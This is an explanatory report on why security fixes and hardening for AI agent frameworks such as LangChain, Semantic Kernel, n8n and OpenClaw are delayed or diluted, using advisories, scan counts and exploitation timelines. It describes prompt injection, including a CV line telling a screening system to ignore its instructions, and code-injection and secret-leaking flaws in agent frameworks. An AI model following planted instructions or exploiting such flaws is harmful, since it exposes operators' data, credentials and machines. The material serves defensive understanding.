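# Why security hardening for deployed AI agents gets delayed or watered down

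## How a security fix reaches someone who runs an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can take actions as well as write text. The model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it, for example to search a database, open a file or run a command. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Developers rarely write all of that software themselves. They build on an agent framework, which is software for building or running AI agents that connects a language model to tools, data and credentials. Examples include LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel.

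CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, described AI agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments when it released joint guidance in May with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The software underneath these agents often needs fixes for security flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories for one framework alone. An advisory is a notice that describes a vulnerability and names the affected and fixed versions. A published fix protects users only if the fixed code runs on the machine where the agent runs, with the protection switched on, and people in several organisations decide whether that happens. Many fixes reach users late or in weakened form, and some never reach them.

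### Why a flaw in a framework is serious

Agents read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, emails and uploaded documents. Prompt injection means planting instructions in that text so that the model follows them. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the models themselves, which have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, or scan for suspicious text, but both methods impose a distinction that the technology lacks. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the software around the model, which determines what a manipulated model can do.

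The resulting damage depends on what the agent can reach. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* of systems that combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Microsoft (2026) added in June that an agent that browses untrusted pages and can also connect to privileged services on its own computer may let a web page's author reach those services.

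Microsoft (2026), in a May post by its security researchers, demonstrated a flaw in the Semantic Kernel framework using a test agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search function with the city "Paris", and the framework's default filter inserted that word into a line of Python code and executed it. A prompt that put code in place of the city could therefore run that code. The framework's developers had anticipated this and written a list of forbidden names, but the researchers built an attack from names that weren't on it. A single prompt opened the calculator on the host computer, a harmless demonstration of remote code execution, which is an attacker's ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. The attack worked only on agents that used one particular data store with its default filter.

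Attackers also want the credentials that agents need for the systems they work with. Microsoft has described how a flaw in LangChain's core package, CVE-2025-68664, could leak them. (A CVE is the public identifier for one disclosed software vulnerability.) LangChain saves data in a format where a reserved key, "lc", marks an item as one of the framework's own trusted objects. The saving functions failed to neutralise that key when it appeared in a user's data, so an attacker could plant an item that the framework would load as trusted, and use it to extract secrets. Cyata, the security firm whose researcher reported the flaw, stressed that it was in the core package rather than in a single tool or integration.

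### From the report to the running agent

A fix usually starts with a private report, and the person who found the flaw decides whom to tell and how long to keep it private. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* asks finders to give maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) a chance to act first. It accepts publication without a fix if the maintainers ask for too long a delay or do not respond. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* gives 90 days as the customary target for a fix but notes that there is no hard rule. Disclosure was easy in the Semantic Kernel case because the finders and maintainers both worked for Microsoft.

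The maintainers then choose a fix. For the hotel-search flaw, they added lists of permitted code constructs and functions, so that the filter rejects anything not listed. Maintainers normally do this work privately, because a public code change can show attackers the flaw before users can install a fix. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* also tells them to prepare an embargo list, which names the parties who learn of a flaw before the public does.

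When maintainers release a fix, they decide which versions get it. LangChain put its fix into two release lines, as versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. Version 0.3.81 was a backport, which means the fix was also applied to an older release line. Without it, users of the older line would have needed a much larger upgrade to get the fix.

Maintainers next write an advisory, and an authorised body issues the CVE. GitHub issued the one for LangChain, and GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) shows that the identifier was reserved on 22 December and made public a day later. An advisory also triggers automatic alerts to developers whose projects use the package. Some maintainers skip the advisory, and GitHub warns that projects often enough fix a recognised security problem without labelling the release as a security fix. Users then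 see a routine update and have no particular reason to hurry.

Many operators (the people or organisations that run an agent) never install the framework directly. They install a dependent, meaning a package or application that uses the framework directly or through another package. The dependent's maintainers decide which versions of the framework to accept, commonly by following semantic versioning, a numbering convention in which only a version with a new first number may include breaking changes, which can make working software or workflows fail. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* gives the example of a package named Firetruck that needs version 3.1.0 of another named Ladder. Firetruck can safely accept every Ladder version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. A fix in Ladder 3.1.1 can therefore reach Firetruck's users without a new Firetruck release, but a fix that exists only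 in Ladder 4.0.0 has to wait until Firetruck's maintainers widen the range.

After a fix is released, the operator must upgrade. Microsoft defines the vulnerable window for Semantic Kernel as the time between installing a vulnerable version and installing 1.39.4 or later, so the release alone does not shorten anyone's exposure. Microsoft also advises operators to search their records for signs of intrusion during that window, since upgrading does not remove an attacker who has already got in.

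The maintainers choose the default setting, but an operator or a developer whose software depends on theirs can often override it. A configuration file from before the upgrade may also carry the old setting into the new version.

### Patches and hardening

A patch is a code change that fixes a specific reported flaw. It usually leaves ordinary behaviour alone. For example, Microsoft could tell Semantic Kernel users that they didn't need to rewrite their agents. Hardening removes or restricts risky behaviour, whether or not anyone has reported a specific flaw. It breaks things more often because some users will have built agents that rely on that behaviour. For example, an agent that loads any kind of saved object stops working when the framework starts to accept only a few kinds.

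One release can contain both a security fix and breaking changes. The LangChain advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-c67j-w6g6-q2cm* reproduces, lists three breaking changes as security hardening, alongside the repair of the "lc" flaw. One of these changes is such a short list. The version numbers barely indicated the breaking changes. SemVer doesn't guarantee stability for versions that begin with 0, but under its rules an update to 1.2.5 should contain only compatible bug fixes, with no exception for security.

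Maintainers therefore face a trade-off when they release hardening. If they wait for a new major version, releases in the current line stay backward compatible (they still run what was built for earlier versions), but systems set to accept only versions below the new one don't get the hardening. If they include it in a smaller release, it reaches more systems, but some of them fail without warning.

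Maintainers have several ways to avoid immediately breaking working systems when they harden software, but all of them leave the risky behaviour available for longer. Deprecating a feature means announcing that it still works but should no longer be used and may be removed. SemVer calls for at least one minor release with that announcement before a major release removes the feature. Staged deprecation retires a feature in dated steps, such as a warning, a changed default and then removal. A feature flag is a setting that turns a behaviour on or off without a new release. An opt-out setting is a feature flag that restores the old, less safe behaviour after hardening.

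### Delay and dilution

Delay is the time between the discovery of a risk and when the fix runs on a given installation. Dilution is the weakening of the fix along the way, which leaves the user with less protection than the fix could have given.

The most familiar form is an opt-out setting with a secure default, meaning it is safe unless the user deliberately loosens it. LangChain's new list of loadable objects defaults to a narrow option, "core", which protects every developer who doesn't switch to the broader "all". Opt-in protection is weaker because it covers only those who turn it on. Microsoft's researchers found a second flaw in Semantic Kernel, in a feature that runs code in an isolated cloud sandbox. The framework had mistakenly offered the model a function for copying files out of the sandbox, and an attacker could use it to plant a script in the host's startup folder. The fix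 took that function away from the model. Copying files into the sandbox could expose keys stored on the host, and Microsoft describes the new protections against this as opt-in. Langflow, a tool for building agents, took several releases to require a login by default.

Some fixes warn users about a risk instead of blocking it. When a user opened a new folder, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask whether they trusted its files, but didn't make clear that answering "yes" let the agent run those files without asking again. Anthropic fixed this by making the question clearer, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025). This is defensible, since running a project's files is much of a programming agent's job, but the protection depends on users, who may click "yes" without reading the question.

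A fix can also cover one code path and miss related ones. *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes a code-injection weakness in smolagents, a framework from the company Hugging Face, to an incomplete fix of a 2025 flaw. The fix left three other functions open to attack. The entry concerns a development version, and its severity rating ranges from low under the newest edition of the scoring system to high under the oldest.

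The mildest remedy is a warning in the documentation, which protects only developers who read and follow it. Docker's *CVE-2025-68665* covers the related flaw in LangChain's JavaScript version, where the maintainers changed the code in several ways and also added written warnings never to fill certain options from user input.

### Three ways of delivering an update

With a hosted service, the provider runs the software and users reach it over the network. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that, as The Next Web reported, let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after a single click on a crafted link. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) told customers that the company had already dealt with the flaw and that they didn't need to do anything. This is the only route that protects everyone at once, but the provider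 sets the pace and outsiders see little of the process. Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in the same product in January 2025, and Willison noted in June that the fix had rolled out; customers had no way to install it sooner. Cloud providers used to disclose such flaws only when customers had to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) changed that policy for the company's own critical cloud vulnerabilities.

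Security fixes can also be slow to reach hosted software. The company n8n sells a hosted edition of its workflow software, which people also use to build agents. Under an earlier rule described in *Update your Cloud version*, n8n emailed customers who had not updated for 120 days and updated their copies 30 days later, so a fix could take about five months to reach them. In *Update your version*, n8n now commits to upgrading every hosted copy at least every two weeks and gives security fixes as the reason.

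The standard installation of Claude Code runs on the user's own machine and updates itself automatically. Anthropic explains that updates install in the background and take effect at the next start, so a session left open keeps running the old version. Users can choose a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind, or turn updates off. Copies installed through package managers such as Homebrew or apt do not update themselves by default. In an advisory that GitLab reproduces, about a file that exposed the agent's answers to other users of the same computer, Anthropic told people on automatic updates that they already had the fix and told everyone else to upgrade. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) records that Anthropic also forced users off versions before 1.0.24.

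Operators who run a self-hosted instance of the software, or use it as a library in their own application, must install the fix themselves. They first have to know that the copy exists, and Microsoft gave LangChain users a search query for finding theirs. A small project may need to change only one line to upgrade, but n8n asks operators of larger installations of its software to back up the database and encryption key, read the release notes for every version they skipped, and run the same version on every process. Reversing an upgrade is harder still, because reinstalling the old version does not undo changes to the database, and restoring the backup discards everything that happened since. n8n recommends updating at least once a month, but an operator who has been through one bad upgrade may well do it less often.

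### How the losses multiply

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a framework's dependents ship its fix, that 60% of their users upgrade, and that 70% of those who upgrade keep the new default. If all the dependents have equally many users, the protected share is

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.336,

or about 34%. No single stage looks disastrous, and repairing one of them helps only so far. The share rises to 42% if every dependent ships the fix, to 48% if everybody keeps the default and to 56% if every user upgrades. Even with 90% at all three stages, 27% of users remain exposed.

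Patch uptake is the share of installations that run a fixed version at a given time. In this example it is 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%. A researcher who checked version numbers from outside would record all of these installations as fixed, including the 14% of all installations whose operators had upgraded and then switched the protection off.

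## Internet scans and attack records: how many servers are fixed, and how soon attacks come

Outsiders can estimate roughly how many servers have a fix by contacting public internet addresses and recording which software and version responds. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malicious activity online, does this daily for every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many addresses to scan in full, so Shadowserver works from a list, according to its *Vulnerable Exchange Server Report* (2021). Other organisations set up decoy servers to record who attacks them and estimate roughly how long operators have to install a fix.

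### How a scanner recognises a product and its version

A web server's reply contains clues about the software behind it, including the page title, the small icon for the browser tab, technical headers and often a security certificate. Researchers collect these clues from copies of the software they have already identified, then look for the same clues on other servers. To search quickly, they compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files and are identical when the files are identical.

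*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes how to identify which version a server is running of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can run commands and use its owner's accounts. The project was earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and its control panel showed the current name in the page title, which gave a rough idea of the software's age. The researchers identified the exact release from the names of the script and style files the page loads, which contain a code that changes with each build.

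The count depends heavily on the search method. Hunt.io found about 17,500 control panels when it searched by page title. It found about 6,800 when it searched by page content, mainly because those searches covered only OpenClaw's default ports (numbered channels for network traffic). Many operators had moved the panel to ordinary web ports, and Hunt.io warned that searching only the default ports misses about half of the exposed copies.

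Most scanners judge whether a server is vulnerable by comparing its software version with the range of affected versions in the advisory. Shadowserver uses this method for most of its verdicts on Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable HTTP Report* (2021), which covers web software in general, lists hosts that "may have a vulnerability".

Some researchers check a server's settings instead of its software version. The security company Wiz examined 3,074 internet-facing copies of LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and AI models. It found that 294 of them, almost 10%, accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). A server running the newest release would fail this test if its operator had never replaced the key. The test shows directly whether each server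 accepts the key, but it requires trying the key on someone else's machine.

### What scans miss and what they count by mistake

Internet scans miss software on a private network or behind a firewall, but those copies can still be at risk. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that one OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, affected even copies that accepted connections only from their own computer. Scans miss these copies too, but the attack reached them through the user's browser, which runs on the same computer.

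Scans cannot read the version of every server they find. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a scan by Censys, which scans all of IPv4 and sells security tools. Censys found 113,926 internet-facing n8n servers and could read the version on 89% of them. Of those, 76%, or about 77,000 servers, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. That is 68% of all the servers found. If every server with an unread version also ran such a release, the share would be 79%, so the unread versions make fairly little difference in this case.

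Decoys, by contrast, inflate the count of vulnerable servers. The security company VulnCheck describes its decoys as real vulnerable hosts, so a scanner that doesn't recognise them will count them as servers their operators neglected to secure. Nobody has published how many of the n8n or OpenClaw servers in these scans were decoys.

A daily scan can miss servers that run only briefly, such as a cloud server that exists for an hour or a Model Context Protocol server that runs only while another program needs it. If a server changes address between scans, a tally that combines several days counts it twice. One address can also host several copies of a server, so counts of instances and addresses may differ widely even when both are correct.

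### The n8n flaw: three counts in one week

The security company Cyera found CVE-2026-21858, a flaw in the workflow software n8n, and nicknamed it Ni8mare. It received the maximum severity score of 10. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) dates the fixed release, 1.121.0, to 18 November 2025 and the advisory to 7 January 2026. The fix had therefore been available for 50 days when most operators first learned of the flaw.

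On Friday 9 January, two days after disclosure, Shadowserver counted more than 105,000 vulnerable n8n instances out of over 230,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. About 54% of the n8n servers that Shadowserver could see were not vulnerable. Many of their operators had presumably installed the fix in a routine update. By Sunday the vulnerable count had dropped to 59,559, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue*.

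Censys counted only 26,512 at around the same time. Its search included every version below 1.121.0, although the official record, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026), lists only versions from 1.65.0 upwards as affected. Censys should therefore have found more vulnerable servers than Shadowserver, but it found only a quarter as many as Shadowserver had on the Friday. This is probably because the two disagree about how many n8n servers there are in total. Even in July, after months of growth in exposed AI software, Censys found only about half as many n8n servers as Shadowserver had in January.

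### Could upgrades explain the fall?

The number of vulnerable servers fell by 43% in two days. One way to judge whether that is plausible is to compute a half-life, the time it takes for half of the unpatched servers to get the fix. If the same fraction of the remaining servers upgrades every day, then

h = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₀ ÷ N),

where h is the half-life, t the time between two counts, N₀ the number of unpatched servers at the first count and N the number at the second. For the weekend this gives

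h = 2 × 0.693 ÷ ln(105,000 ÷ 59,559) ≈ 2.4 days.

At that rate only about a dozen vulnerable servers would have been left on the whole internet a month later.

If all 230,000 servers were vulnerable when n8n released the fix, the drop to 105,000 over the 52 days before the weekend implies a half-life of about 46 days. Upgrades would then have had to be nearly twenty times faster between Friday and Sunday than before.

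Upgrades probably sped up somewhat, because the advisory and the news coverage had only just appeared. A hosting company might also have upgraded thousands of customers at once. But some operators may have taken their servers offline or put them behind a firewall, which lowers the count without fixing the servers. TechRadar mentions restricting public access as a stopgap for those who couldn't upgrade. Shadowserver may also have corrected its test. The total number of n8n servers on the Sunday would help to separate these explanations, because it falls when servers are disconnected but not when they are upgraded. The news reports give a total only for the Friday.

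A correction to the count seems at least as likely as a mass upgrade to explain the weekend drop. The Censys and Shadowserver counts differed by more than that drop, so errors of that size clearly occur. The 2.4 days is therefore not a reliable estimate of how fast operators upgrade.

The 46-day figure is a better estimate, but still a rough one. Servers installed after 18 November would normally have started with the fix, and versions older than 1.65.0 never had the flaw. Both make upgrading look faster than it was. If Shadowserver's Friday count was too high, it makes upgrading look slower than it was. Using the Sunday count instead gives a half-life of 28 days since release. The published numbers fit a half-life of four to seven weeks, though the true figure could be longer.

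Counts for other n8n flaws can't extend this series because Shadowserver tracks each flaw separately, and each has its own range of affected versions. Upgrading to 1.121.0 fixed Ni8mare, but Rapid7 listed another critical flaw that affected versions below 1.121.3, and a third that affected versions from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, n8n 2.0, a major release with stricter defaults. An operator who upgraded to 1.121.0 could therefore still be listed as vulnerable in the next count. This is also why Censys's 76% is so much higher than Shadowserver's Friday share of 46%. Censys includes any server that lacks even one of the critical fixes it covers, so each new fix adds servers that were previously up to date.

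### Whether an outdated server is open to attack

King (2026), in *The Ni8mare Test*, objected that these totals are a weak guide to danger. King works for Horizon3.ai, which tests its customers' defences, and wrote that none of those customers' n8n servers could be exploited through this flaw, even those running vulnerable versions. An attacker needed a public web form that the operator had built in n8n and a way to retrieve the contents of the server's files. A default installation doesn't provide both.

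King also searched for servers with a chatbot component that might provide the way out, and found 76 among roughly 70,000 n8n servers. That is about 0.1%, but King acknowledged that other routes exist. Rapid7 likewise describes a flaw that lets an attacker read files if the server has a suitable form, and that leads to remote code execution in some cases. Censys, by contrast, described full control of the server without mentioning the form.

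The objection is a good reason not to read "105,000 vulnerable instances" as 105,000 servers that a stranger could take over, but it is weaker evidence about n8n servers in general. Companies that pay for security testing are probably more careful than the average operator, and King doesn't say how many of them use n8n. King also wrote only one day after disclosure. VulnCheck later listed n8n among AI products with flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, though the list doesn't name the flaw.

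King's argument matters less to the question of delay. An operator still running a vulnerable version seven weeks after the fix is slow to upgrade, whether or not this flaw could hurt them, and will probably be about as slow when a flaw does put them at risk. King also advised installing the latest version, but not as the top priority.

### OpenClaw: 63% of what?

In February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 exposed instances on 28,663 addresses, with 12,812 open to remote code execution and 63% of deployments vulnerable. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) relates both the 12,812 and the 63% to the 28,663 addresses. But 12,812 is 45% of the addresses and 32% of the instances, so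 it doesn't match the 63% on either basis.

Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives two more possible denominators. An early search by page title found 24,034 instances, and 23,505 of the 40,214 that SecurityScorecard later found by icon had an active control panel. SecurityScorecard also linked 1,493 instances to known vulnerabilities and 549 to earlier breaches. Adding these two counts to the 12,812 makes 14,854.

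| Denominator | Count | Open to remote code execution (12,812) | All three groups added (14,854) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances found by icon | 40,214 | 32% | 37% |
| Unique addresses | 28,663 | 45% | 52% |
| Instances found by page title | 24,034 | 53% | 62% |
| Active control panels | 23,505 | 55% | 63% |

The only combination that gives 63% is the sum of the three groups as a share of active control panels, though SecurityScorecard may have reached its figure another way. If it did add the groups, the 63% is a poor measure of missing fixes, because it includes servers that SecurityScorecard had linked only to past breaches and counts any server in two groups twice.

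SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* later put the vulnerable share lower, at 35.4%. That matches the 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses reported in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*.

The version data suggest that the real share was higher than any of these. SecurityScorecard found that 78% of exposed instances still carried the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, and HEAL Security describes those versions as lacking the fixes of 29 January. It isn't clear why SecurityScorecard flagged fewer than half that share as vulnerable. The 78% is the most useful of these figures for measuring patch uptake, because the scanner could observe the names directly. The remaining 22% had not necessarily upgraded, though. OpenClaw was spreading quickly, and some of them may have been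 new installations made after the fix.

### Why the OpenClaw count kept rising

After a flaw becomes public, the number of vulnerable servers normally falls from one scan to the next, but the number of exposed OpenClaw instances rose. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 12 February 2026) reported a total more than three times SecurityScorecard's original count. SecurityScorecard attributed the growth to new users.

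The figures offer little support for the idea that new users made things worse by installing old versions, for example from an outdated guide or a ready-made cloud image. If old versions had driven the growth, most of the added addresses should have been vulnerable. But as SecurityScorecard's count rose from 28,663 addresses to 42,900, the number of vulnerable instances rose by only 2,388, or 17% of the 14,237 added addresses. The vulnerable share of new installations could be higher than that, because upgrades elsewhere would have offset some of the increase.

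Part of the rise from 24,034 to 40,214 probably came from a wider search rather than new installations, because the search method changed from page titles to icons. The number of instances that SecurityScorecard linked to earlier breaches rose from 549 to 53,300, nearly a hundredfold. Real break-ins are unlikely to have caused such a jump so quickly, so the company must have changed how it matched instances to breaches.

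*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a review published on GitHub, disputes SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw accepts connections from the whole network by default. Based on the code of a February release, the review found that this was true of the setup for Docker, a system for running software in isolated containers. The ordinary installation accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, and OpenClaw would not start with wider access unless the operator had set a password or token. The project had tightened that last check on 26 January.

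Both sides may be right, because they were looking at different versions. The reviewers read the current code, but 78% of the exposed instances ran older versions. The reviewers acknowledge this and call updating the most important step. The product included the hardening by the time of the scan, but most of the servers SecurityScorecard could see didn't have it.

### From disclosure to the first attack

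Langflow's maintainers published the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. The flaw let attackers run code remotely without a password. Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys within hours of the advisory. According to its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attempt to exploit the flaw came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. No attack code was public yet, and Sysdig concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* adds that attackers first stole data from a decoy shortly before 25 hours had passed.

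This record gives precise times but little evidence of scale. Sysdig saw six source addresses in 48 hours and thought that four of them probably belonged to one operator. Attacks on decoys also don't show how many real users were harmed. The decoys were not running when the advisory came out, and attackers may have reached other servers before they found Sysdig's, so the first attack came at most 20 hours after the advisory.

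Attackers may not wait for the advisory. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit these days*, relays an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after developers of an OCaml project shared a fix for discussion, his website began to receive probes for the flaw. He took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code, and showed with AI agents that a slight hint could be enough to find a bug. One website's logs are weak evidence of how common this is. A probe is only a check for a weakness, and servers on the open internet receive many of them, so the timing could be a coincidence.

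The same post describes a delay for defenders. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said that GitHub used to assign a CVE within two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. The project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. Craig-Wood now publishes fixes before the CVE is assigned. An operator whose alerts depend on the CVE may therefore learn of a fix weeks after it became visible in the public code.

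### Most flaws are never attacked

The first attack usually takes much longer than twenty hours to come. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws by the day of publication and 39% within 31 days. Of the 495 flaws, 30% were more than a year old.

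The 495 flaws equal 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the ratio a year earlier at 1.9%. The 495 include many flaws from earlier years, so the ratio is not quite the share of the year's flaws that attackers exploit, though people often read it that way. About 200 of the 495, equal to around 0.6% of the new CVEs, had been public for a month or less. That share will grow as attackers exploit more of the 2026 flaws.

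The ratio has fallen mainly because the number of recorded flaws has risen sharply. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported in November that the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice that of 2025, and that researchers had found most of the flaws with help from AI. Some of the increase comes from old records that GitHub and VulnCheck have added to their catalogues, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. The number of newly exploited flaws also rose, by 10% over the previous half-year, so the falling ratio doesn't mean there were fewer attacks.

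VulnCheck's count also depends on someone noticing and reporting an attack. The company's own decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's official catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. An operator who waited for CISA to list a flaw would have missed the other 49.

AI products, including Langflow, n8n, OpenClaw and LiteLLM, accounted for 28 of the 495 exploited flaws. VulnCheck doesn't report how many flaws in AI products were published over the same period, so these data don't show what share of them were exploited. The 1.4% is an average over all software, much of which can't be reached from the internet. The risk is surely higher for a flaw in an internet-facing agent server that needs no password.

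### What the timings imply for a deprecation period of months

Maintainers who retire a risky feature gradually often give users several months to adapt. If the feature contains a flaw that attackers will exploit, then judging by VulnCheck's median, a 90-day warning period is slightly more likely than not to end after the first known attack. But most flaws never reach the list of exploited flaws, and for an average one, a long warning period probably weakens security only a little and keeps many users' workflows from breaking.

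The time operators take to upgrade adds to the warning period. With a half-life of 46 days, 90% of existing servers would have a new default about 153 days after its release. If the maintainers first spend 90 days on warnings, the total would be about 243 days. This assumes that nobody switches early and, optimistically, that the slowest operators upgrade at the same rate as everyone else.

Dropping the warning period wouldn't protect users from an attack like the one on Langflow. At the same half-life, only about 1% of servers would have the fix 20 hours after its release. In the n8n case, the 50 days between the fix and the advisory helped, as many operators updated in that time without knowing the update was urgent. The official record listed no exploitation when it was last updated on 12 January. But delaying the advisory works only as long as nobody recognises the flaw from the public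 code change, and Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that maintainers can rely on that less and less.

VulnCheck's timings don't apply directly to hardening, because there may be no specific flaw and no CVE from which to count the days. But when maintainers publish a deprecation notice, they reveal which behaviour they consider dangerous, months before they remove it. If attackers can use AI tools to turn that hint into a working attack, the notice may shorten the time defenders have.

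The reasonable length of a warning period depends mostly on who can reach the feature. Several months are defensible if an attacker would already need an account on the server, or if the software accepts connections only from its own computer. Such a delay is very hard to defend if any stranger can use the feature over the internet. For flaws exposed this way, VulnCheck cites a CISA directive that calls for patching in as little as three days when there is also evidence of exploitation or the attack is easy to automate. Maintainers can meet such a deadline by changing the default at once and including an opt-out setting, so that users whose workflows break still have months to adjust.

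## Package records: how fixes pass through software that depends on other software

An internet scan can show which version of n8n a server runs, but usually not the versions of the packages inside it. It shows even less about an agent that a company has built on LangChain, because the framework's name rarely appears on the agent's web page. To study these packages, researchers use package records, which are the lists of required packages that developers publish with their code and the release dates of those packages. Most of the studies use npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, or its counterparts for Python (PyPI) and Java (Maven Central).

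### Ranges, pins and lock files

A project's direct dependencies are the packages its own code uses. Those packages have dependencies too, which become the project's indirect dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) sampled 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm and found a median of 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies in the finished software. Developers normally choose versions only for the direct ones.

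Developers can give each direct dependency a version range or a pin. In npm, the range "^1.2.0" accepts 1.2.0 and later versions below 2.0.0, so a fix in 1.2.1 arrives with the next fresh installation. A pin accepts exactly one version, so someone has to edit it before any fix can arrive. A lock file records the exact version of every package, direct and indirect, so that later installations use the same versions. It works only for the top-level application, because an npm package can't pass its lock file on to the applications that use it.

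Suppose a company's application, Helpdesk, uses a package called ChatWrapper, which in turn uses an agent library called AgentLib:

Helpdesk → ChatWrapper (range ^2.0.0) → AgentLib (pinned to 1.2.0)

AgentLib's maintainers fix a serious flaw in version 1.2.1. Helpdesk's developers reinstall everything, but the newest ChatWrapper still requires exactly AgentLib 1.2.0, so they get the vulnerable version again. Adding AgentLib 1.2.1 to Helpdesk's own dependency list doesn't help. npm can install both versions side by side, but ChatWrapper keeps using the old one. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so they report a conflict and stop.

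Helpdesk gets the fix once ChatWrapper's maintainers publish a release with a new pin. Some package managers let Helpdesk's developers override the pin, but ChatWrapper's maintainers may never have tested the resulting combination. If ChatWrapper had used the range "^1.2.0", a fresh installation would have included the fix without any work by ChatWrapper's maintainers. Helpdesk's own lock file could still have kept it on the old version until someone updated the file.

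### How long dependents take

*Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula, German and colleagues, 2017) examined about 4,600 GitHub projects and found that 81.5% kept outdated dependencies. An outdated package isn't necessarily vulnerable, so the paper's survey of developers whose projects contained a vulnerable version is more informative about security. Of those who answered, 69% said they hadn't known about it, and these developers then moved away from it promptly. For many of them, the delay came from not knowing, so more time to adapt would not have shortened it.

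Decan, Mens and Constantinou (2018), in *On the impact of security vulnerabilities in the npm package dependency network*, analysed nearly 400 security reports from six years in a network of more than 610,000 packages, but considered only direct dependencies. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019), in *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes*, also followed fixes through indirect dependencies, using reports published between April 2009 and August 2020. When the fix was in a package's newest release line, direct dependents took a median of 164 days to adopt it. Packages that relied on those dependents took another 157 days, and packages one step further removed took another 130.

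Adding the three medians gives roughly 451 days, or about 15 months, for an application three steps away, though medians don't add up exactly. Direct dependents moved faster when the flaw was more serious, taking a median of 91 days for high-severity flaws and 194 for medium-severity ones.

Part of the explanation is that fixes are easy to overlook. In a sample of 231 npm releases that contained a fix, Chinthanet and colleagues found that the fix was a median of 10 lines long, while the whole release changed a median of 219. Dependents had also fallen behind. When maintainers published a fix as a patch-level release, the smallest kind of update, only 21% of the direct dependents that responded made a patch-level update themselves. Another 59% moved up by a minor or major version, and the rest removed the package. A fix that is trivial for an up-to-date project can therefore require a substantial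 migration for one that has skipped earlier releases.

Python projects show a similar delay. Alfadel, Costa and Shihab (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Python Packages*, studied 2,224 active GitHub projects, with data up to June 2021. They found that 55.6% had at least one release with a vulnerable direct dependency, and that projects took a median of seven months to move to a safe version. Severity made no detectable difference to the delay. The seven months are counted from the project's own vulnerable release, so they may include time before a fix existed. Release schedules also affected the delay, because projects took a median of three months to publish a new release.

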